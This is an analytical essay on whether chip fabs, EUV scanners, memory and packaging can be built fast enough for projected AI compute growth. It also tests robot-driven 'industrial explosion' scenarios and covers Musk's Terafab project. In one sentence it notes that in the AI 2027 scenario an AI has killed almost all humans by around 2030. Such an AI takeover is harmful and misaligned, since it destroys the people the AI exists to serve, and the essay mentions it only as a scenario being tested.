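The largest clusters have grown more slowly than Aschenbrenner assumed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems grew about 2.5 times a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6 times a year. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 becomes one of about 24 million in 2030, a quarter of his figure. But some companies started ahead of his schedule. The same dataset lists xAI's Colossus with 200,000 chips, and a starting point twice as large would double the 2030 estimate.

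### Projections in gigawatts

Newer projections often measure computing capacity in electrical power rather than in number of chips. According to Stellar Moments' summary of a February 2026 interview, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei expects the industry's computing power to grow about threefold a year. He put it at 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, 30 to 40 in 2027, 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029.

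Tripling gigawatts is harder than tripling H100-equivalents, because chips do more computing per watt every year. Epoch AI found that performance per watt improved by a factor of 1.28 a year between 2010 and 2024. If performance per unit of chip area improves by a factor of 1.35 a year, power draw per square millimetre rises by only about 5% a year. To triple gigawatts in a year, factories would then have to make about 2.8 times as much chip area.

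In March 2026, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems takes about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers. Amodei's 100 gigawatts would therefore need about 5.5 million N3 wafers. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, TSMC makes at most 5.1 million N3 and N5 wafers a year combined, for all its customers.

EUV scanners set a further limit. Each N3 wafer passes through a scanner about 20 times, and a gigawatt of AI chips takes about 2 million passes once the other wafers are included. A scanner that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so producing a gigawatt of chips a year needs about three and a half scanners. Patel expects chipmakers to own about 700 scanners by the end of 2030, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if they made only AI chips. He leaves out further improvements in scanner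 speed, which would raise the limit, but he also counts machines delivered too late to produce much that year.

If Amodei's figure for 2029 means capacity added that year, it is above that limit. If it means total capacity, the industry would have to add 200 gigawatts in 2029, which would require every scanner expected in 2030.

Enverus, an energy-data company, has a far more cautious base case, in which yearly AI chip production rises from 1.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 25 in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which would draw over 10 gigawatts. At that power per H100-equivalent, designers sold roughly 9 gigawatts of chips in 2025, so production needs to grow only about 1.2 times a year to reach 25 gigawatts. Enverus also expects AI's share of EUV passes to rise only to about 30% by 2030. By Patel's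 arithmetic, 30% of all scanners could make chips for 60 gigawatts a year.

| Projection | Stated growth per year | Growth in chip area per year |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, largest cluster at a constant share | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| Aschenbrenner, chips shipped | About 2 times | About 1.5 times |
| Epoch AI, GPU dies | 1.3 to 2 times | 1.3 to 2 times |
| Amodei, gigawatts | About 3 times | About 2.8 times |
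| Enverus, gigawatts from 2025 to 2030 | 1.2 to 1.3 times | 1.1 to 1.3 times |

### The last order dates for 2030

By Wei's rule of thumb, a company has to start a fab between January 2025 and January 2027 for it to reach full output by January 2030. If reaching full output by the end of 2030 is enough, the company has one more year. The next table uses the longer and more specific lead times of recent projects.

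| New capacity | Latest start for full output throughout 2030 | Latest start for any accelerators by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge fab in the United States | November 2023 to February 2025 | August to November 2026 |
| Leading-edge fab in Taiwan | June 2025 to September 2026 | March to June 2028 |
| DRAM fab in South Korea | February 2025 to February 2026 | About June 2027 |
| New packaging plant | January to July 2027 | November 2028 to May 2029 |
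| Packaging line in an existing building | August 2027 to March 2028 | June 2029 to January 2030 |

*The ramp-up is one to two years for fabs and, as an assumption, one year for packaging. The DRAM dates use the pace of SK hynix's first Yongin fab, and the last column allows six months from the first wafers to finished HBM.*

Only logic and DRAM fabs that companies have already started can run at full output for all of 2030. New fabs in Taiwan and South Korea can still add partial output that year, but in the United States the deadline for starting such fabs has just passed or is about to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five years as the time needed to build a fab, which would make the deadlines for Taiwan even earlier.

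### Which orders are missing

Aschenbrenner's scenario requires AI chip production, measured by area, to triple between 2027 and 2030. If TSMC's total advanced capacity grows by 25% a year, it will nearly double in those three years, and AI's share of that capacity will have to rise from about 43% to two thirds.

TSMC has announced plans with dates for most of the growth in 2027 and 2028, but few for 2029 and 2030. Its N3 and N5 lines made at most 430,000 wafers a month in the third quarter of 2026. If capacity grows by 35% in 2027 and 25% in 2028, growing by 25% a year in 2029 and 2030 would add roughly 400,000 wafers a month, the equivalent of four Gigafabs. Some of the 13 plants TSMC plans in Taiwan may be meant to provide this capacity, but it hasn't said when they will open. The fourth Arizona fab could contribute from 2029, but the later Arizona plants and a possible Texas site have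 no dates. TSMC is also talking to Musk's Terafab project but insists on running any joint fab itself (张).

Analysts forecast that TSMC will spend 21 to 45% more in 2027 than it budgeted for 2026, which looks low for this purpose. By the ratio in Epoch AI's study, such increases would expand wafer capacity by 11 to 24% a year.

AI can reach a two-thirds share only if other customers give up wafers or stop growing. Patel says phone and computer makers have no more capacity to hand over. That seems too strong, since he also expects phone sales to fall from 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027. But the fall would come mainly in cheap phones, which use few of the newest wafers.

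Memory is further behind than logic. If HBM grows by 33% a year, as SK hynix forecasts, supply in 2030 will be 4.2 times that of 2025. In Aschenbrenner's projection, chip area would grow to six to nine times its 2025 level. Yongin's second fab and Samsung's P5 open too late to close the gap, so memory makers would have to approve further DRAM fabs by about mid-2027 or convert more lines. Otherwise designers would have to put less memory beside each die. If chip area grows by only 1.25 times a year after 2027, the forecast HBM supply is nearly enough.

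Packaging has no firm orders for 2030, and none are due yet. To grow in step with chip area, CoWoS capacity would have to rise from the 260,000 wafers a month expected at the end of 2028 to about 410,000 to 550,000 by the end of 2030. TSMC can decide on most of that increase between the start of 2027 and mid-2029.

### Can enough money speed this up?

Aschenbrenner considered the buildout "intense, but doable". He argued that if AI earned enough, companies would invest trillions of dollars, including over $1 trillion for new fabs, memory and packaging. He thought the biggest obstacle might be that TSMC was "not even trying", because it expected AI demand to grow by only 50% a year. Epoch AI's estimate similarly depended on developers being willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

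AI investment is ahead of his schedule. He expected about $500 billion in 2026, but Epoch AI wrote in May that capital spending was approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion. Suppliers are expanding in response. TSMC is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once, up from four or five in the past, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. ASML plans to raise its capacity for standard EUV scanners by about 30% in 2027, according to capitalregimeintelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, though an analyst on TSMC's July call dated the expansion to 2028. Four months earlier, Patel had expected ASML to make only 80 scanners in 2027, up from about 70 a year.

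Money spent after the order date can't buy capacity that doesn't exist. By Patel's account, which he partly pieced together from supply-chain data, Google asked TSMC for many more wafers in late 2025, after demand for its AI products had jumped. TSMC answered that it was sold out and could perhaps supply 5 to 10% more in 2026. Amodei gave a similar reason why Anthropic had not signed for $10 trillion of computing power from mid-2027: "First of all, it can't be produced" (The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks*).

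In the short run, extra money mostly raises prices. The research firm Omdia expects world chip revenue to grow by 94% in 2026, mainly because of memory (Cyprus Mail's *AI bottlenecks set to continue until 2027, Omdia says* (2026)). The industry association SEMI expects sales of chipmaking equipment, which determine later output, to grow by a little over 23%. Memory makers stopped building fabs in 2023, when they were losing money. Patel says they started again only three to six months after prices rose, so he doesn't expect meaningful new fabs before late 2027 or 2028.

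Even an order placed in time can be delayed if the supplier has to place orders of its own. Patel thinks cleanrooms limit chip production in 2026 and 2027, and EUV scanners from 2028 or 2029. ASML, which makes the scanners, depends on Zeiss for their optics, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand specialists at Zeiss do this work. He also says each supplier builds a little less than its customer asks for, because it trusts the forecast less. TSMC still shows some of that caution. Wei said in October that the company would expand at full speed but was planning prudently for 2027, because high component prices and the economy were hurting consumer markets (聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026)).

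Evidence since 2024 supports Aschenbrenner's view that suppliers are willing to build, but most of the spending he projects comes too late to prompt new fabs for 2030. If investment rises smoothly between his figures, from $150 billion in 2024 to $8 trillion in 2030, three quarters of the total falls in 2029 and 2030. A fab started then would not be finished in time to supply chips in 2030, even in Taiwan. For that money to buy more chips rather than raise their price, suppliers would have to order fabs in 2027 on the basis of revenue that AI companies expect only two or three years later.

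Few suppliers or investors are likely to go that far ahead of sales. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies prefer to scale up about tenfold at a time and check the results before paying for the next step. A tenfold step every two years gives Aschenbrenner's growth rate of 3.2 times a year. If each step has to wait for new fabs, growth falls to 2.2 times a year when a step takes three years and 1.8 times when it takes four.

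## Testing scenarios in which chip production doubles within a year

In some scenarios, AI and robots expand industry by themselves, and output doubles about once a year or even every four to eight months. Chip production can't keep up with that at today's construction times. If capacity doubled every six months and a fab took three years to build, companies would need 63 times the installed capacity on order. Such growth would require shorter lead times as well as more orders. With abundant AI and robot labour, a copy of an existing fab might start production 10 to 16 months after the decision to build it, compared with 28 to 31 months in Taiwan now. This rough estimate assumes that toolmakers have parts in stock.

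### How fast industry grows in the scenarios

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three ways AI could speed up its own progress: better software, better chips and more chips. Better software needs no factories, and an existing fab can often make a better chip design, so construction times mainly limit the number of chips. In AI 2027, AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027 mostly through better software, and the robot factories come afterwards.

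*The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes three stages by which the factories might follow. In the first, AI directs human workers, which the paper argues could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. If that takes three years, output would double every 11 months even in this first stage. Robots then replace the workers, and with current technology the robots and factories could build a copy of themselves about once a year. The last stage is nanotechnology, which we can't test against today's construction times.

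In the later part of AI 2027, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where AI plans the factories and governments waive the usual rules. By the end of that year the zones make a million robots a month. On its own, the robot economy would double in about a year, but trade with the human economy speeds it up. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explain that a young robot economy can buy supplies from the human economy and take its equipment apart for materials. Overall, economic growth speeds up by about one and a half orders of magnitude, which would shorten a doubling time of 20 years to seven or eight months.

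The most detailed argument comes from Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he says a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. In the calculation, which he sets out in *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), AI does all the mental work and robots do all the physical work. A robot costs $30,000, works almost around the clock and pays for itself in about six weeks. Labour then no longer limits production, and growth depends on how quickly machines and buildings can produce more machines and buildings. Binder calculates that speed from US government tables that show what each of 398 industries buys from the others, assuming that all output goes into expansion.

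*The AI industrial explosion part 3* also lets the economy change how it makes things. The economy stops building offices, uses cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and returns to older methods that need more labour but less equipment.

| Scenario | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar, robot factories | About 1 year |
| AI 2027, robot economy without trade | About 1 year |
| AI 2027, whole economy | 7 to 8 months |
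| Binder, today's methods, everything reinvested | 9 to 14 months |
| Binder, today's methods, with some consumption | 14 to 26 months |
| Binder, methods adapted to cheap labour | 4 to 8 months |

These are doubling times for industry as a whole, once it has reorganised. Binder expects that reorganisation to take several years, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. None of the scenarios gives a separate doubling time for chips, but an economy run by AI can't keep doubling for long unless chip production also keeps doubling.

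### Why chips would start late

Output that doubles every six months grows fourfold in one year and 64-fold in three. With a lead time of three years, the backlog therefore has to be 63 times the installed capacity. Designers sold roughly 9 gigawatts of AI chips in 2025, and 64 times that is 576 gigawatts a year. By Patel's arithmetic, making those chips would take about 2,000 EUV scanners, but he expects chipmakers to own only about 700 by the end of 2030.

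An economy that has become much larger might be able to place such orders, but no plant it ordered would open before the first lead time had passed. If the AI in AI 2027 began designing fabs in July 2028 and built them at the current Taiwanese pace, the fabs would start production between November 2030 and February 2031, by which time AI has killed almost all humans in the scenario.

Binder shows with a simple equation why long lead times matter so much. Suppose that each dollar of plant produces *a* dollars of new plant a year, and that the new plant takes some time to start working:

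growth rate = a × e^(−growth rate × lag)

If *a* is 1, industry doubles about every 8 months without a lag and every 22 months with a lag of two and a half years. Making the factories twice as productive shortens those 22 months to 16. Cutting the lag to one year instead shortens them to 15. At high growth rates, it therefore helps more to build faster than to make each factory more productive. (Binder counts only about half of the construction time as lag, because builders use up materials gradually.)

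His part 1 assumes an average lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment. These lags are far too short for a fab, though they may be fair for industry in general. Part 3 gives each industry its own lag and adds time for starting up a chip plant.

In a comment on part 1, a reader argued that chip production could still be the bottleneck, because nobody knows whether more spending can make up for long lead times in such a complex industry. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy can compensate for long lead times by building more chip plants. He added that he hadn't studied the question in detail.

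Robots probably wouldn't need many chips at first, judging by his own figures. He assumes that a robot's AI needs 1 petaflop per second (a million billion calculations), although plausible estimates vary by a factor of 10,000. A server with eight H100s provides about 30 petaflops per second, so making a million robots a month would take about 3.2 million H100s a year, or 5% of the 60 million H100-equivalents in Dean's forecast for 2027. If robot production doubled every year and chip production didn't grow at all, robots would need the whole supply after a little over four years. The reader had guessed that the bottleneck might appear after the fourth doubling. It would appear sooner if robots need more computing power, or if other AI work keeps most of the chips, as it presumably would.

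### Which steps could get shorter

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States, considers a scenario in which AI does all digital office work at ten times human speed. It estimates that advanced chip capacity would then grow by 16.8 to 18.2% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14%. At those rates, capacity would double in 4.1 to 4.5 years instead of 5.3.

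He calls those growth rates a guess, and they are probably too low. TSMC's capacity at 5 nanometres and below is likely to grow by 30 to 45% in 2027 without any such AI, so 14% can't be a physical limit. Physical processes determine how long each fab takes to go from order to operation, but not how many fabs companies order at the same time. His account of the individual steps is more useful than his growth rates.

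**Design, permits and building.** AI could do most of the design work very quickly and prepare the permit applications, but a government would still have to approve them or waive the requirement, as in AI 2027. Concrete often takes about a month to reach full strength. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robots working around the clock could put up industrial buildings in three to six months. That seems optimistic for a fab, since Taiwanese crews already work around the clock and take 13 months.

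An EUV scanner takes 12 to 18 months from order to delivery, according to the engineer. Assembly takes four to five of those months, and assembly and installation in the fab together take seven to nine. For the rest of the time the customer waits for parts or for its turn. Binder leaves these queues out of his calculation because they reflect a shortage of capacity rather than the work itself. That is reasonable if toolmakers expand as fast as everyone else, but they can't at the start. Grinding the optics and calibrating the scanner also take time that better planning can't remove.

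The engineer doesn't think technicians are a serious constraint, because entry-level workers can train in 8 to 10 weeks. But a lack of skilled installation workers delayed TSMC's first fab in Arizona, which suggests that labor can be a serious constraint at least at that stage. Capable robots would help with installation.

**Test runs and yield.** A wafer can spend months in the fab, and engineers discover many defects only when it comes out. A change at step 50 may cause a fault at step 350. AI can analyse the results and choose the next settings much faster than people, and it can try many settings on different wafers at once. But if each run takes three months, only four can be done in sequence each year. Simulation can't replace the runs yet, because nobody understands all the interactions between steps. This learning has historically taken one to two years on a new process, but it should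 take much less time in a copy of a working fab.

| Step | Today | With abundant AI and robot labour |
|---|---|---|
| Design and permits before building starts | 6 months in Taiwan, 14 in the United States | Close to zero |
| Building and cleanroom | 13 months in Taiwan, 24 in the United States | 3 to 6 months |
| Supply of an EUV scanner | 12 to 18 months | 4 to 5 months, with parts in stock |
| Tool installation | 3 to 4 months for a scanner | 3 to 4 months |
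| Qualification | Most of the rest of the 9 to 12 months after tools arrive | 3 to 6 months |

*Steps in building a copy of an existing fab. The qualification time in the last column assumes one or two runs of three months each.*

Toolmakers can assemble the scanners while robots put up the building. In the fastest case, the scanners are ready after four months, installation takes three and a single test run takes three, for a total of 10 months. In the slower case, the building takes six months, installation four and two test runs six, for a total of 16 months, about as long as TSMC now takes to start a packaging line in an existing building.

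The estimate could be too short or too long. If a scanner still took 12 to 18 months to arrive, the total would be 18 to 28 months. A process that doesn't work yet would add a year or two. But wafers now queue because chipmakers keep their tools busy, so a fab with idle tools could finish its test runs sooner. AI might also find ways to install tools faster.

| Doubling time | Lead time 10 months | Lead time 16 months | Lead time 30 months | Lead time 36 months |
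|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.8 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 7 |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 3.0 | 12 | 22 |
| 6 months | 2.2 | 5.3 | 31 | 63 |
| 4 months | 4.7 | 15 | 180 | 511 |

*Capacity that must be on order, as a multiple of installed capacity.*

With lead times of 10 to 16 months, doubling capacity every year looks feasible. TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2025, with similar lead times for lines in existing buildings. Doubling every four months would still require outstanding orders for 5 to 15 times the installed capacity.

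Toolmakers would have to expand at the same rate, and they have their own lead times. The Samsung engineer says he would change his mind if AI helped ASML go from about 65 scanners a year to more than 200 within two years. But growth from 65 to 200 in two years would mean doubling only about every 15 months. If ASML and its suppliers had to build new plants, the first big increase in chip production would come well after the 10 to 16 months.

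### Wartime factories and car plants

AI 2027 compares the robot economy to the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a million superintelligences could organise such a conversion about five times faster, though they say they are very uncertain. A fivefold speed-up would cut the lead time of a Taiwanese fab to about six months, well below the 10 months estimated above.

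Conversion also requires suitable factories. A car factory can make robot bodies, pumps or steel frames for fabs, but it can't make N3 wafers without a cleanroom and EUV scanners. Chipmakers can convert their own plants, as TSMC does when it turns N5 lines into N3 lines, but many of those lines already make AI chips. If AI had 43% of N3 and N5 output and took the rest, its supply would grow 2.3-fold. Supply that doubled every six months would reach that limit in about seven months. The industry could expand older processes more easily, because they don't need EUV, but their chips do less computing per watt.

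Robot production faces a similar problem, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Output of all types of robot now doubles about every three years, and it can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of precision reducers, the gears in robot joints, currently limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year, 30 times current output. The million robots a month in AI 2027 would be 24 times that limit, although many of them would not be humanoid.

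To support a doubling time of about a year, the scenario also cites the fact that a car factory makes more than its own weight in cars every year. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that Tesla's Shanghai factory weighs well under a million tons and makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year. A fab makes far less than its own weight in wafers. A 300-millimetre wafer weighs about 130 grams, so a fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month produces roughly 150 tonnes of them a year, which is less than the weight of a single 180-ton EUV scanner.

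Weight is a poor measure of a chip's value. At $20,000 per wafer, the same fab would sell $24 billion of wafers a year, close to the engineer's upper estimate of what a leading-edge fab costs to build. Its owner could therefore afford to expand quickly, but would have to buy scanners from another industry, whose capacity would limit how many fabs the owner could equip.

### Terafab

Elon Musk's Terafab is an attempt to build chip plants faster than the established companies do. He announced it in March 2026 as a joint venture between Tesla and SpaceX. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project* reports that he wanted to put logic, memory, packaging, testing and mask-making in one building. He said the world produces about 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year, 2% of what his companies would eventually need. He aimed to produce up to a terawatt a year, mostly for satellites,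 but gave no date.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Musk announces a fab on Tesla's campus in Austin, at a reported cost of $20 billion |
| April | Intel joins, and work starts on a research plant in Austin |
| May | SpaceX applies to build in Grimes County, Texas, for $55 billion and possibly up to $119 billion |
| August | The first phase of the Grimes County complex has a budget of $16.8 billion |
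| October | Construction of the first phase starts, and Musk confirms talks with TSMC |

Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) reports the April and May events and the TSMC talks, and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reports the August budget. The plan calls for 100 million square feet (about 9.3 million square metres), more than 200 times the cleanroom area of a big fab, though much of the space would presumably not be cleanroom.

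The first phase of Elon Musk's chip factory was the largest non-residential building project to start in the United States in October, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026), a Hungarian news report. That is a real commitment, but only to a small part of the plan. Patel estimates that making a terawatt of chips a year would need about 3,500 EUV scanners. At 80 a year, ASML would take more than 40 years to make them.

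The schedule is much less clear than the budget. *Tesla and SpaceX Terafab* (Alex, 2026) mentions test chips in 2027 and a 2028 timeline, but it is weak evidence because it appeared in a local Charlotte publication. The test chips could come from the research plant in Austin.

| Pace after the start of construction in October 2026 | First volume production |
|---|---|
| Exyte's figure for Taiwan, plus tools | August to November 2028 |
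| Exyte's figure for the United States, plus tools | July to October 2029 |
| Wei's two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

To start production in 2028, Terafab would therefore have to build about as fast as TSMC does in Taiwan. By Wei's rule of thumb, Terafab would then need another one to two years to reach full output. Nenni (2026), in *TSMC to Elon Musk*, agrees with Wei that there are "no shortcuts", and TSMC's own fabs broadly fit Wei's figures.

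There are also reasons to think a newcomer could be faster. Construction started about five months after SpaceX applied to the county, whereas Exyte allows 14 months for design and permits before an American fab breaks ground. Some of the design work may have happened earlier, and builders can start on the foundations before the rest of the design is ready. Grimes County gave the project a full property tax exemption in return for fixed payments.

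Terafab's main customers will be its owners. TSMC has to guess which of its customers will win orders, but Musk can build for Tesla and SpaceX alone and accept the risk of idle capacity. "We need the chips, so we build the TeraFab," he said. His companies will keep buying from TSMC, Samsung and Micron, so they don't depend entirely on when Terafab opens.

Musk argues that putting everything under one roof would let engineers make a chip, test it, revise the mask and start again without shipping wafers between sites. This would speed up design, but probably not by much, because each wafer would still spend months in the fab.

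Terafab's greatest disadvantage is that Tesla and SpaceX have no leading-edge process of their own. If they developed one from scratch, volume production would begin between 2031 and 2033, based on Wei's figure of five to seven years. Intel or TSMC could supply a process that already works, but TSMC has insisted on running any joint fab itself. Musk has said his companies will build and run Terafab, though TSMC might lease part of it.
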